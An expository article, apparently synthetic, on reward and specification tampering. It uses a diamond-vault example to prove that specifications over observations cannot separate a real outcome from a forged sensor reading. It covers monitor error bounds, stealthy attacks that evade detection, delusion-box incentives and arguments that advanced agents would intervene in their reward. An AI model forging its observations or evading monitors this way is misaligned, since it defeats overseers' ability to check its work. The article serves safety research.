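# Why specifications over observations cannot tell a real outcome from a tampered sensor

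## Background: traces, propositions and hidden state

Engineers who want a machine to carry out a task have to describe it in a form that a computer can check. This description is called a *specification* in both reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and formal verification, where engineers prove that a system meets its requirements. It is often a condition on a sequence of events, such as "the robot fetches the coffee and then goes to the office" or "the valve never opens while the pump is running". The computer checks the condition using data from sensors. If the agent can interfere with those sensors, the check can pass even though the task was not done.

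As a small example, an owner leaves a diamond in a vault for one night, with a camera pointing at it and an agent in charge. The agent can guard the diamond, in which case the diamond is still there in the morning with probability 0.9. Or it can tape a photograph of the diamond over the camera and leave the vault unguarded, which lowers that probability to 0.4. The camera shows "diamond" if the diamond is there or the photograph is up, and "empty" otherwise.

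The numbers are arbitrary, but the situation comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered a model that predicts what cameras will record and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted results look good. They pointed out that some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is about the problem of distinguishing cases where the diamond "actually" remains in the vault from cases where it only appears to.

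### The vault as a decision process

The usual mathematical model of an agent that cannot see everything is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a set of observations, and the probability of each observation in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the vault, a state specifies whether the diamond is present and whether the photograph covers the lens, so there are four states. The night begins with the diamond present and the lens clear. The actual state at any moment is called the *hidden state* because the agent and the owner see only what the camera shows.

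A *run* is one complete history of the world, with its hidden states, actions and observations. (Authors differ on how much to include. Some count only the states, others the states and actions.) The *observation trace* of a run is just the sequence of sensor readings, in order. With one reading in the evening, before the agent acts, and one in the morning, the vault has four possible runs:

| Run | Hidden state in the morning | Observation trace | Probability, given the action |
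|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded, kept | diamond present, lens clear | diamond, diamond | 0.9 |
| Guarded, lost | diamond absent, lens clear | diamond, empty | 0.1 |
| Taped, kept | diamond present, lens covered | diamond, diamond | 0.4 |
| Taped, lost | diamond absent, lens covered | diamond, diamond | 0.6 |

Three of the four runs have the trace "diamond, diamond". Runs that differ in hidden state but produce the same observation trace are *indistinguishable*.

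An agent that cannot see the state can still keep track of how likely each state is. Its *belief state* is a probability distribution over hidden states, given everything it has seen and done so far. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, give the standard rule for updating it. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief in a state *s′* is

b′(s′) ∝ ω(o | s′) · Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) · b(s),

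where *p* is the transition probability, *ω* is the probability of the observation, and the sign ∝ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the agent guards and the camera then shows "diamond". With a clear lens an absent diamond cannot produce that reading, so the agent's belief that the diamond is there rises from 0.9 to 1. If the agent tapes up the photograph, the camera shows "diamond" either way, the observation carries no information, and the belief stays at 0.4.

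The agent has access to its own actions, but a *monitor*, a program that reads measurements and checks whether a requirement holds, may have only the camera readings. If the monitor assigns the two actions equal prior probability, then after a "diamond" reading it should assign a probability of (0.45 + 0.2) / (0.45 + 0.5), or about 0.68, to the diamond being there. Recording the agent's actions would help the monitor tell guarding from taping, but not distinguish the two taped runs, because they have the same actions and readings and differ only in whether the owner still has a diamond.

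### "Always" and "eventually"

We can state the owner's requirement precisely using *atomic propositions*, which are basic statements that are either true or false at each step. In the vault example, we need only one, "the diamond is in the vault", written *d*. The *label* of a step is the set of propositions that hold at that step, so here each label is either {d} or the empty set. A run yields a sequence of labels.

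Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is a language for making statements about such sequences. It adds operators for time to the ordinary "and" and "not". "Eventually d" holds if *d* is true at some step, now or later. "Always d" holds if *d* is true at every step. Both formulas hold on the label sequence {d}, {d}. In the sequence {d}, { }, the diamond is there in the evening and gone in the morning. "Eventually d" still holds because of the evening step, but "always d" fails. The owner wants "always d", or "always diamond".

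The full logic describes infinite sequences and can express requirements such as visiting a place infinitely often. For one night, the version for finite sequences is enough. *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses that version and relies on the fact that every formula in it has an equivalent finite automaton, a device with a fixed list of internal states and rules for moving between them.

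### A reward machine for the same task

A *reward machine* is a finite automaton that reads a label at each step, changes state according to the label, and outputs a reward. It handles tasks in which the reward depends on what happened earlier. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent on a 12-by-9 office grid that receives a reward of 1 for reaching the office, but only if it has been to the coffee machine first. The agent's position alone does not determine the reward, so the reward machine's state records whether the agent has been to the coffee machine.

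The machine for the vault has two states, "intact" and "lost". It starts in "intact", and the first label it reads is the one for the morning, since the diamond is in the vault every evening when the watch begins. While the machine is in "intact", a label that contains *d* keeps it there and gives a reward of 1. A label without *d* moves it to "lost" and gives 0. It then stays in "lost" and gives 0 for every later label. Over a single night, the machine gives 1 if "always d" holds and 0 if it does not. Over a week, it would give 1 for each morning before the first loss. If a thief returned the diamond on the fourth day, the reward would stay at 0 because the machine's state records the loss.

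The formula and the machine both use only the sequence of labels. A requirement that depends only on this sequence is a *trace-based specification*.

### What the labelling function reads

The *labelling function*, a rule separate from the formula and the machine, determines which atomic propositions hold at each step. The vault example has two candidates. One uses the hidden state and puts *d* in the label exactly when the diamond is in the vault, while the other uses the observation and puts *d* in the label exactly when the camera shows "diamond". They agree on every run except the one in which the agent tapes up the photograph and the diamond disappears.

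That one run is enough to reverse which of the two actions is more likely to satisfy "always d". With labels from the hidden state, guarding satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and taping with probability 0.4. With labels from the camera, guarding still satisfies the same formula with probability 0.9, but taping satisfies it with probability 1.

Textbook definitions usually evaluate propositions on the hidden state. For example, *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) describes the labelling function as a classifier that maps each state to truth values. The agent there sees the state, so it makes no difference whether propositions are defined over states or observations. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) keeps the same definition for a POMDP, where the agent does not see the state. The objective is to maximise the probability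 that the hidden states satisfy the formula, even though the agent has to choose its actions from its belief. This surely captures what the owner wants, which is a diamond rather than a sensor reading. It is also easy to compute in a simulator, where the state is a variable in memory.

A real vault has no such variable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car at an intersection, which must use cameras and laser scanners with a partly blocked view to infer whether a pedestrian is crossing. They therefore define reward by a true labelling function over states but withhold that function from the agent, which gets only estimates computed from its own history. Their method does need the true rewards during training, so somebody must have access to the hidden state at that stage. Parac, Ardon and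 colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, also note that labelling functions often rely on an internal state that is unavailable in real settings, so they use a model that interprets images to do the labelling. They measure how often this model errs by comparing its labels with the true ones on a sample of recorded runs. Those error rates are not guaranteed to hold for a run in which the agent has put a photograph in front of the camera.

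Other work defines the labels over observations from the start. The labelling function of Toro Icarte and colleagues takes the previous observation, the action and the new observation. One of their test environments has three rooms and a hallway, and the agent, which sees only the room it is in, earns a reward for finding and eating a cookie. Labels over observations do no harm there, because the agent always sees correctly whether it has just eaten a cookie. In the vault, the observation no longer determines whether the proposition is true once the agent has the photograph. The notation does not show this difference. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) defines atomic propositions as having truth values "for a given state s or observation z", which allows both readings.

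The distinction matters especially for reward machines. Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Integrating active sensing into reactive synthesis with temporal logic constraints*, noted that two histories can look the same to a system and yet leave the automaton for its specification in different states. If the labels come from the hidden state and the agent tapes, the vault's machine ends in "intact" when the diamond stays and "lost" when it goes. An agent with only the camera cannot tell which of these states its reward machine is in. Labels from the camera remove this uncertainty, but the machine then ends in "intact" in both cases. In general, a trace-based specification with labels from observations must give indistinguishable runs the same verdict.

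A better reward machine cannot always make up for poor labels. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) describes a coffee-delivery task in which the estimated labelling function is ambiguous about which squares hold the coffee and the office, so no reward machine that reads those labels can encode the true reward.

### Noise and tampering

*Sensor noise* is error that occurs at rates the agent's actions do not change. *Input tampering* changes how the readings depend on the world, so that the reward or the specification is evaluated on false information, as when the agent tapes up the photograph. *Reward-function tampering* changes the program that computes the reward but not the readings, as when the agent rewrites the vault's machine so that every label earns a reward of 1. The distinction between the two kinds of tampering follows Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021),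 in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

Severe noise can be manageable if the sensor's error rates are known. Parac, Nodari and colleagues give their office agent a coffee detector that is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not a coffee machine is present. Only 2 of the 108 squares have a machine, so when the detector fires, the probability that the agent has found coffee is only about 0.65. Anyone who knows the detector's error rates and the share of squares with machines can calculate that probability and act on it. In the vault, however, the agent chooses the error rate. When the diamond is gone, the probability that the camera shows "diamond" is 0 if the lens is clear and 1 if the agent has put up the photograph.

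Input tampering is hard to define because, in one sense, the photograph changes nothing about the camera, which still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues raise this case and answer it by looking at how the readings relate to the features of the world that matter for the task, here the presence of the diamond. An agent tampers when it pushes that relation outside the range its designers intended. Turning the camera a few degrees may be within that range, but covering it with a picture is not. The definition therefore depends on the designers' intentions, and two people could disagree about a borderline case. Tampering does not require electronics or a break-in. In the simulated room of *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a cleaning agent can either carry dirt to a bin or cover the dirt with a rug, and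 a cheap dirt sensor gives the same reading afterwards.

Tampering is also narrower than the general problem of agents that exploit badly written goals. If the owner had asked only for "eventually diamond", an agent could satisfy the request by doing nothing, without tampering with the camera. A better formula would fix that mistake, but as long as the labels come from the camera, no formula can distinguish a real diamond from a photograph taped over the lens. To know whether the diamond is there on a given morning, the owner needs something besides the reading, perhaps a second sensor the agent can't reach, a reliable model of how vaults and agents behave, or a view of what the agent itself has computed. The remaining questions are which of these can separate a real diamond from a photograph, under what assumptions, and whether agents ever tamper with sensors in practice.

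## Proof that runs with the same observations get the same verdict

Taping a photograph over the lens defeats "always diamond" when the labels come from the camera. It would also defeat any other condition that a computer evaluates on the camera's readings, and the proof is short. Write O(r) for the observation trace of a run r. A labelling function L turns that trace into a sequence of labels, and a specification V turns the labels into a verdict, so the verdict on the run is V(L(O(r))). For two indistinguishable runs r₁ and r₂,

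O(r₁) = O(r₂), hence L(O(r₁)) = L(O(r₂)), hence V(L(O(r₁))) = V(L(O(r₂))).

The proof assumes only that L and V always give the same output for the same input. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves the same lemma for every kind of evaluator. If an evaluator perceives two situations alike, then anything it computes from its perceptions, such as a verdict, a self-report or a monitor's flag, is the same in both.

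Indistinguishability sorts the runs into groups, with every run in exactly one group. Fu and Topcu partition the state space this way, counting two states as *observation-equivalent* if the system observes the same facts in both. Bozianu, Dima and Filiot (2014), in *Safraless Synthesis for Epistemic Temporal Specifications*, extend the relation from single states to whole runs. The vault's four runs fall into two groups: the three with the trace "diamond, diamond", and the one in which the agent guards and the camera shows an empty vault. A pass-or-fail specification over camera labels gives every run in a group the same verdict, so only four such specifications are possible. One passes every run, one passes none, one passes only "diamond, diamond" and one passes only "diamond, empty". None passes exactly the two runs in which the owner still has a diamond.

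The converse also holds. If no successful run shares a trace with a failed one, a specification can list the traces of the successful runs and accept only those. *Opacity of Discrete Event Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this condition for systems that produce sequences of events, some of them invisible to an observer. No sequence in one set can be mistaken for a sequence in another exactly when the two sets have no observation in common. The vault meets the condition if no photograph is available, since the morning observation is always "diamond" when the diamond was kept and "empty" when it was lost.

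One of their examples shows how an attack removes that separation. The observer can't see *b* but can still tell the event sequences *abc* and *af* apart, because they appear as *ac* and *af*. If an attacker can replace *c* with *f* before it reaches the observer, *abc* can also appear as *af*. On seeing *af*, an observer who knows about the attack has to allow for both sequences, but one who doesn't know rules out *abc*, even when it happened, because without an attack it would appear as *ac*. Similarly, an owner who has never thought of photographs will be certain the diamond is there after every "diamond" reading.

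### A richer language does not help

Temporal formulas and reward machines depend only on the label sequence, so the proof applies to them directly. In two runs with the same label sequence, a reward machine goes through the same states and gives the same reward at every step, so the total reward is also the same, whether or not later rewards are discounted.

A neural network that scores the outcome from video is also a function, so it gives identical videos identical scores. If the network draws random numbers, identical videos get the same distribution of scores. Mahran handles this case by counting the random seed as part of the input. Better training data would not help the network tell identical videos apart. If someone who knows the truth labels two identical videos "real" and "fake", a classifier can learn from them at most how often such a video is real. The proof sets no limit on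 memory or computing power, so a program in a general-purpose language can separate runs with the same observations no better than a two-state automaton can.

Work on reward machines often assumes that this problem does not arise. Parac and colleagues require the labelling function to keep enough information about the history that the sequence of labels determines the reward. Camera labels do not meet that requirement in the two taped runs, because the traces are the same but the owner would want to give a reward of 1 for one run and 0 for the other.

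A specification can also refer to what the owner knows. Bozianu and colleagues use a logic that adds an operator K, for "the system knows that", to linear temporal logic. K *d* holds at a point in a run if *d* holds at that point in every possible run with the same visible history, so K *d* has the same value in indistinguishable runs. If the owner cannot rule out taping, the requirement "the owner knows in the morning that the diamond is there" fails on all three runs with the trace "diamond, diamond", including the one in which the agent guarded the vault and kept the diamond safe. The requirement never holds when the diamond is missing, but neither action in this vault can satisfy it. It would become useful if the owner could rule out taping on other grounds, because a "diamond" reading would then be enough.

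### From runs to policies

An agent chooses a policy, a rule for acting, and chance does the rest. The expected score of a policy π under a trace-based specification is

Σₒ P(o | π) · V(L(o)),

where the sum runs over all observation traces o. The policy enters only through the probabilities of the traces. Two policies that induce the same distribution over traces therefore get the same expected score, however differently they treat the diamond.

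In the vault, the two distributions differ slightly:

| | Guarding | Taping |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "diamond, diamond" | 0.9 | 1 |
| Probability of "diamond, empty" | 0.1 | 0 |
| Probability that "always diamond" holds, camera labels | 0.9 | 1 |
| Probability that "always diamond" holds, hidden-state labels | 0.9 | 0.4 |

A specification could exploit the difference only by rewarding the sight of an empty vault more than the sight of a diamond. Suppose it gives a reward of x for "diamond, diamond" and y for "diamond, empty". Guarding then gets 0.9x + 0.1y on average and taping gets x, so guarding gets more only if y is greater than x. Such a specification does favor the right one of these two actions, but an agent that could throw the diamond out would get even more reward by doing so.

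The reading also tells an overseer very little about the diamond. If the overseer cannot see the action and gives taping a prior probability of q, then after a "diamond" reading the probability that the diamond is there is

(0.9 − 0.5q) / (0.9 + 0.1q).

At q = 0.5 this gives the earlier figure of about 0.68, so the camera reading has raised the probability by about three percentage points from 0.65. If the overseer thinks taping is unlikely, with q = 0.1, the probability after the reading is 0.93. If the agent is certain to tape, it is 0.4, the same as with no camera. The answer depends mainly on what the overseer believes about the agent, which the camera cannot supply.

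### The error bound for monitors

A monitor that could detect the taping might not need to judge the diamond. It can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, when it flags a night of honest guarding, and a miss, when it passes a night of taping. The bound on these errors uses the *total variation distance* between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome.

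Let R be the set of traces that the monitor flags, P the distribution of traces under guarding and Q the distribution under taping. The false-alarm rate is P(R) and the miss rate is 1 − Q(R). Their sum is 1 − (Q(R) − P(R)), and the bracket cannot exceed the total variation distance, so

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests. They also show that equality holds for the monitor that flags any trace at least as probable under tampering as under honest behaviour.

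The distance in the vault is 0.1, so the two error rates of any monitor must add up to at least 0.9. The best monitor flags every night the camera shows "diamond". It never misses a taping, but it raises a false alarm on 90 per cent of honest nights. The error rates add up to 1 for a monitor that never raises an alarm, and also for one that flips a coin.

Using the camera to detect whether the diamond is missing works only slightly better. If both actions are equally likely, the diamond is missing with probability 0.35, but the probability that it is missing and the camera shows this is only 0.05. An alarm that sounds when the camera shows "empty" is never false, but it misses six out of seven losses. The bound for this question is also 6/7, so no other rule for reading the camera has a lower combined false-alarm and miss rate.

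When tampering reproduces the honest distribution exactly, the distance is 0 and the error rates add up to at least 1. No detector can then flag attacked operation more often than normal operation, so none does better than guessing. Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, use this as their definition of a strictly stealthy attack. Their definition covers all possible detectors, whereas much earlier work was limited to whether an attack got past one particular kind.

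Access to the agent's internal computations does not remove the bound. *The Agent Knew* (2026) considers pairs of worlds with the same task, tools and random seed that differ in a fact the agent has not yet seen. Until the agent sees that fact, everything it has read has the same distribution in both worlds, and so do its internal activations, which are a function of what it has read. A monitor given all of this can tell the worlds apart no better than chance, so the paper proposes a second channel that fetches the missing fact before the agent acts. In the vault, the agent's activations might well reveal that it put up the photograph, but not whether the diamond survived the night behind it, because the agent has no more evidence about that than the camera gives.

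### Requirements that no one can evaluate

When the task is specified over camera labels and both traces read "diamond, diamond", no sentence in the language is true of the run where the diamond is kept and false of the run where it is lost. With labels from the hidden state, "always diamond" expresses the difference, and the remaining problem is getting evidence of whether it is true. For example, under the true labelling function of Li and colleagues, every run has a definite correct reward, but an owner with only a camera cannot work out what it is.

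If the specification cannot express the difference between a real outcome and a tampered sensor, its author has to change what the atomic propositions refer to. If it can express the difference but nobody can evaluate the specification, the owner needs more evidence about the world. Replacing temporal logic with a reward machine, or a reward machine with a neural network, solves neither problem. A requirement over hidden states can still be useful when nobody can check it on a finished run. With a reliable model of the vault, the owner can calculate in advance that guarding is more likely to satisfy the requirement, and choose guarding for that reason.

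Whether an agent can meet a requirement can also depend on its evidence. Bozianu and colleagues discuss a toggle switch connected to a light that may be broken. The system sees only the light and must always know the position of the toggle. A lit bulb means that the toggle is on, but a dark one is consistent with either position. If the system starts by knowing that the toggle is on, it can succeed by switching it off and leaving it there. If it starts with a dark bulb and no other information, it has already failed. Only the initial knowledge differs between the two cases, since the formula, the switch and the light are the same.

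### Tampering that leaves a mark

The proof applies only to runs with identical traces, and forgeries are often imperfect. A photograph might curl at one corner or fail to darken at dusk. If the camera records the flaw, the traces differ, and a specification can give the runs different verdicts.

Small differences also add up over repeated runs. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) applies the error bound to telling machine-written text from human text. As long as the two distributions differ at all, the distance between collections of n samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. If the owner puts a diamond in the vault on 30 independent nights, an agent that tapes every time produces 30 "diamond" mornings for certain, while one that guards every time does so with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. A monitor that flags a perfect month therefore catches every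 such taper with a 4 per cent false-alarm rate, although it could barely tell the two agents apart after a single night.

A careful agent could tape up a picture of an empty vault one night in ten. Its readings would then have the same distribution as a guard's, so no number of nights would expose it. But its score under "always diamond" would drop to 0.9, so it would lose the extra reward that taping offered and save only the effort of guarding. Khazraei and Pajic's definition of a nearly undetectable attack limits the total evidence over all time. Some earlier definitions limited the evidence per time step, which allowed the total to grow until a detector that ran long enough could detect the attack.

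Even when a monitor detects the photograph, we can conclude only that the agent taped it up, because the diamond is still there in 40 per cent of those runs.

### More sensors

A new sensor can separate runs that were previously indistinguishable. Mahran proves that an added monitor improves on the existing ones exactly when it separates some pair of situations that none of them separates. A second camera behind the same photograph adds nothing, whatever its resolution. A scale under the diamond helps because it separates the two taped runs.

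This works as long as the agent cannot influence the scale. Mahran considers an agent that controls one channel while the others stay accurate, and an evaluator that rejects any combination of readings that no real situation would produce. The agent can then pass off one situation as another only if every channel outside its control reads the same in both. A picture of a diamond above an empty scale would fail the check. If the agent can also put a stone of the right weight on the scale, a new run with a photograph, a stone and no diamond has the same readings as honest success. The proof applies to this larger set of runs as it did to the original four. Control theorists have a matching proof for linear systems, which determines how many sensors can give false readings before the true state can no longer be recovered.

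Fu and Topcu let their system take *sensing actions*, each of which reveals whether some formula is true and so narrows the set of states the system considers possible. Opening the vault to look inside would be a sensing action. They assume that sensing does not change the facts and that its result is true. With a sufficient set of sensing actions, their method satisfies the specification with probability 1. The second assumption is the one that matters for a tampered vault, because an agent that can also forge the inspection would violate it.

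### A trusted record of actions

Guarding and taping are different actions, so a record of actions can distinguish runs that look the same on camera. The proof still holds if "trace" means the sequence of both actions and observations, but fewer runs then share a trace. Toro Icarte and colleagues give their labelling function these same inputs.

Everitt and colleagues consider *history-based* rewards, which can depend on every action and observation so far. They show (Claim 7) that if some deterministic policy, one that always does the same thing after the same history, reliably performs a task, then there is a history-based reward for that task that avoids the input-tampering problem. The reward function gives reward only while every action in the history is the one that policy would have taken. To get the reward, an agent must follow the policy, which performs the task. In one of their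 grid worlds, an agent can push a diamond into a goal area or visit a square that adds fake diamonds to its observations. Rewarding the agent only for moving one step up, one step to the right and then standing still makes it push the real diamond.

The idea is credited to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which gives it as an existence proof. If any histories count as acceptable behaviour, a reward function can reward the agent exactly when its history is one of them. The paper also lists what could go wrong when a reward model learns such a function from human feedback. The model may be too small to represent the function, there may be too little data, or the model may generalise wrongly to new histories.

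Everitt and colleagues call their own solution "perhaps impractical", because a designer who can write down the right policy might as well program the agent to follow it. Reinforcement learning is meant to let the agent search for good ways of doing a task when the designer knows only what success looks like, and a reward for a single policy leaves nothing to search for. The solution also requires that a reliable policy exist. In an uncertain environment, such a policy usually has to react to what happens, which it can do only if the observations contain some information about the task. In the vault, even the guarding policy fails one night in ten, and an agent rewarded for guarding would receive the reward on those nights too.

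A compromise is to reward a "diamond" reading unless the record shows that the agent touched the lens. Guarding then earns 0.9 on average and taping earns 0, and the agent remains free to find better ways of guarding. This works because there is only one way to tamper in the vault and the owner knows it. An agent that used a method missing from the owner's list would earn the full reward. The agent must also be unable to edit the record, since otherwise it could forge the record just as it can forge a sensor reading.

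The proof also applies to rewards based on the agent's belief state, because, as Everitt and colleagues note, that state can contain no more information than the history it summarises. A reward equal to the agent's belief that the diamond is there would rank the two actions correctly, since the belief averages 0.9 after guarding and stays at 0.4 after taping. These match the hidden-state figures, which the agent can recover from a record of its actions and an accurate model of how well each one protects the diamond. The two taped runs still both earn 0.4, even though only one leaves the owner with a diamond.

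## Theory of incentives: when an agent does better by forging its observations

An agent that can forge its readings undetected may still have no reason to do so. In the vault example it has a reason, because taping up the photograph earns more than guarding when the reward depends on the camera. That comparison assumes the agent knows about the photograph and knows it will fool the camera. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an agent would do if it were unsure whether it could forge anything.

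### The delusion box

The agent is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment consistent with its history and takes the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run it, but it suits this question because bad planning cannot explain its choices.

A *delusion box* is a function d that sits between the world and the agent. The world produces an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). At first d passes every observation through unchanged, but at each step the agent chooses both an action in the world and a program for d. The photograph works like a delusion box with only one program, since it turns any view of the vault into "diamond".

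A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to give it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the comparison as two bounds:

value of using the box ≥ P

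value of not using it ≤ rP + (1 − P)

The first bound counts nothing for the case in which there is no box. The second assumes that honest work would then earn the full reward of 1. Both choices favour honesty, so the agent will certainly use the box once the first bound is larger than the second:

P > rP + 1 − P, hence P(2 − r) > 1, hence P > 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.9, the break-even point is about 0.91. With r = 0.5, it is about 0.67, so an agent with a harder task needs less confidence in the box to do better by forging its observations. Only an agent that already earns the full reward honestly has nothing to gain by forging them.

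The agent may switch well before this point. If honest work earns r whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing, the break-even point is P = r, which is 0.5 instead of 0.67 for the harder task. If a failed attempt loses no reward, because the agent can go on guarding while it tries, any P above zero is enough. Hibbard also points out that an agent can explore until P is as close to 1 as the argument requires. He notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, and they call their own results "statements" rather than theorems.

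### Three agents that use the box and one that does not

Ring and Orseau made the same kind of argument for agents with other aims. Their goal-seeking agent earns a value of 1 once, when its observations satisfy a goal, and that value halves with every step it takes to get there. Suppose the agent needs l steps to reach the goal honestly, the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal has m steps, and the box exists with probability P. Forging is worth at least P · 2⁻ᵐ and honest work at most 2⁻ˡ, so the agent forges if P exceeds 2ᵐ⁻ˡ. If honest work takes five steps and forging takes two, the agent forges when the probability that the box exists is more than one in eight. If both take equally long, forging has no advantage. This agent's goal is a trace-based specification whose labels come from observations, much like "eventually diamond" judged from camera images.

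The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes fewer mistakes learning that there is a box than it would learning how the whole world behind the box works. Once it gives more than half its probability to environments with a box, it programs the box to produce a sequence of observations it can predict perfectly.

The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because it aims to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns most from observations it did not expect, and it expects whatever it has programmed the box to show. Watching the box's output never rules out any environment that contains a box, while unaltered observations could narrow these environments down towards the true one. Ring and Orseau claim that the optimal version of this agent, which knows its environment fully, will not use the box *consistently*, though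 it may still use it occasionally.

This agent would be little help to a diamond's owner. It would keep the lens clear, but it prefers unpredictable readings, and a guarded vault is fairly predictable. The morning reading carries about 0.47 bits of information after a guarded night and 0.97 bits after an unguarded one, when the diamond survives with probability 0.4. By that measure, the agent would do better to leave the vault unguarded. Hibbard objects more generally that the agent's utility function is too specialised to serve as a pattern for agents whose goals people choose. He proposes instead to define goals over a model of the environment that the agent learns.

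Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to rewrite the agent's code. An agent with a delusion box earns the maximum reward for as long as its code stays the same, so it only has to protect that code. In a simplified case with only two possible programs, they argue that the optimal reinforcement-learning agent acts exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The reinforcement-learning agent can also watch for threats while using the box, because it overwrites only the reward and leaves the rest of its observation unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can't see the real environment while using the box.

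### A causal model of tampering

The delusion box gives the agent complete control over what it observes. Everitt and colleagues cover partial control as well. In their model, the observation at time t is

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the hidden state and Θₜ is a parameter that sets how the features relevant to the task appear in the observation. In the vault, Θ records whether the photograph covers the lens. Input tampering then means pushing Θ outside its intended range.

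They analyse the model with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph that has a node for each decision, each reward and each other variable, with arrows for causal influence. In such a diagram of the vault, the agent's action A can affect its reward R along two paths:

A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → O₂ → R₂

Guarding raises the reward along the first path, and taping raises it along the second. Everitt and colleagues call an event an *instrumental goal* if the agent can cause it and it increases the reward the agent observes. Their Claim 6 is that a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function.

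In a grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent does better by forging its observations. One square of the grid adds fake diamonds to the agent's view. The agent sees only the four squares above and to the right of it, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. The fakes move with the agent as it walks, and adding a fifth clears them all. The agent earns the most by collecting four fakes and then walking to the goal area, without pushing any real diamonds.

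Claim 6 uses the word "may" because an arrow in the diagram means only that one variable *can* depend on another. Under the actual probabilities, it might not. If the owner gave the same reward for every reading, the path through Θ would still be in the diagram, but taping would gain the agent nothing. Showing that an incentive exists therefore requires putting in numbers, as in the grid or the delusion-box inequality. The diagram alone can show that an incentive is absent. If no chain of arrows runs from the action through a variable to the reward, the agent cannot raise its reward by changing that variable, whatever the numbers are and however capable the agent is. This conclusion depends on the designer having drawn every arrow that exists in the world. A designer who leaves out the arrow from the agent to the scale under the diamond, for example, has assumed that the agent cannot reach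 the scale.

The diagram also shows a reason for an agent to leave its sensors alone. Everitt and colleagues mostly assume that the agent and the reward function use the same observation. Because the agent chooses its next action from this observation, there is a further path, Oₜ → Aₜ → Rₜ₊₁. Suppose a thief might come in and tear the photograph down. An agent that has covered the only camera will not see the thief coming, and may lose more reward as a result than it gains from the photograph. If the agent has its own camera and the owner bases the reward on a different one, the agent loses no information by covering the owner's camera, so its net incentive to tamper is stronger.

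### How an agent could come to prefer the reading

Both models start with an agent that maximises the reward it observes. An agent in training could instead conclude that its reward comes from the diamond and never think about the camera. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would not settle for this conclusion. Cohen explained the argument and its six assumptions in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

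He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. The display is always right, so the setup removes any difficulty in measuring what people want. The agent can still model its reward in two ways: as the number on the display (the *distal* model) or as the number that reaches the camera (the *proximal* model). The two numbers have always been equal so far, so no amount of past data favours either model.

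A sheet of paper with a different number on it, held between the display and the camera, would settle the matter. The reward would follow the paper, and an agent that ran this test would drop the distal model and start to plan around the camera. Whether an agent would get that far depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Where Cohen sees it failing |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that a policy can do without working out its goal as it goes |
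| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents built to violate it, one of which Cohen has designed |
| It does not start out treating the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one | A chess program, for which "I am rewarded for winning" is much the simpler hypothesis |
| Experiments cost it little | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
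| Some course of action open to it would secure lasting control over its reward | An agent sealed in with its operator, whose task ends before the operator leaves |
| It can beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win | He offers no exception |

The third and fourth assumptions are a matter of degree. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.9 per step, a test forfeits one step's reward, and the agent gives the proximal model a probability of p. If that model is right, forging adds 0.1 to the reward at each later step, so the test is worthwhile when 0.1 · p · n > 0.9, where n is the number of later steps the agent cares about. This requires n to exceed 900 if p is one in a hundred, and nine billion if p is one in a billion. An agent that looks five steps ahead would not run the test in either case.

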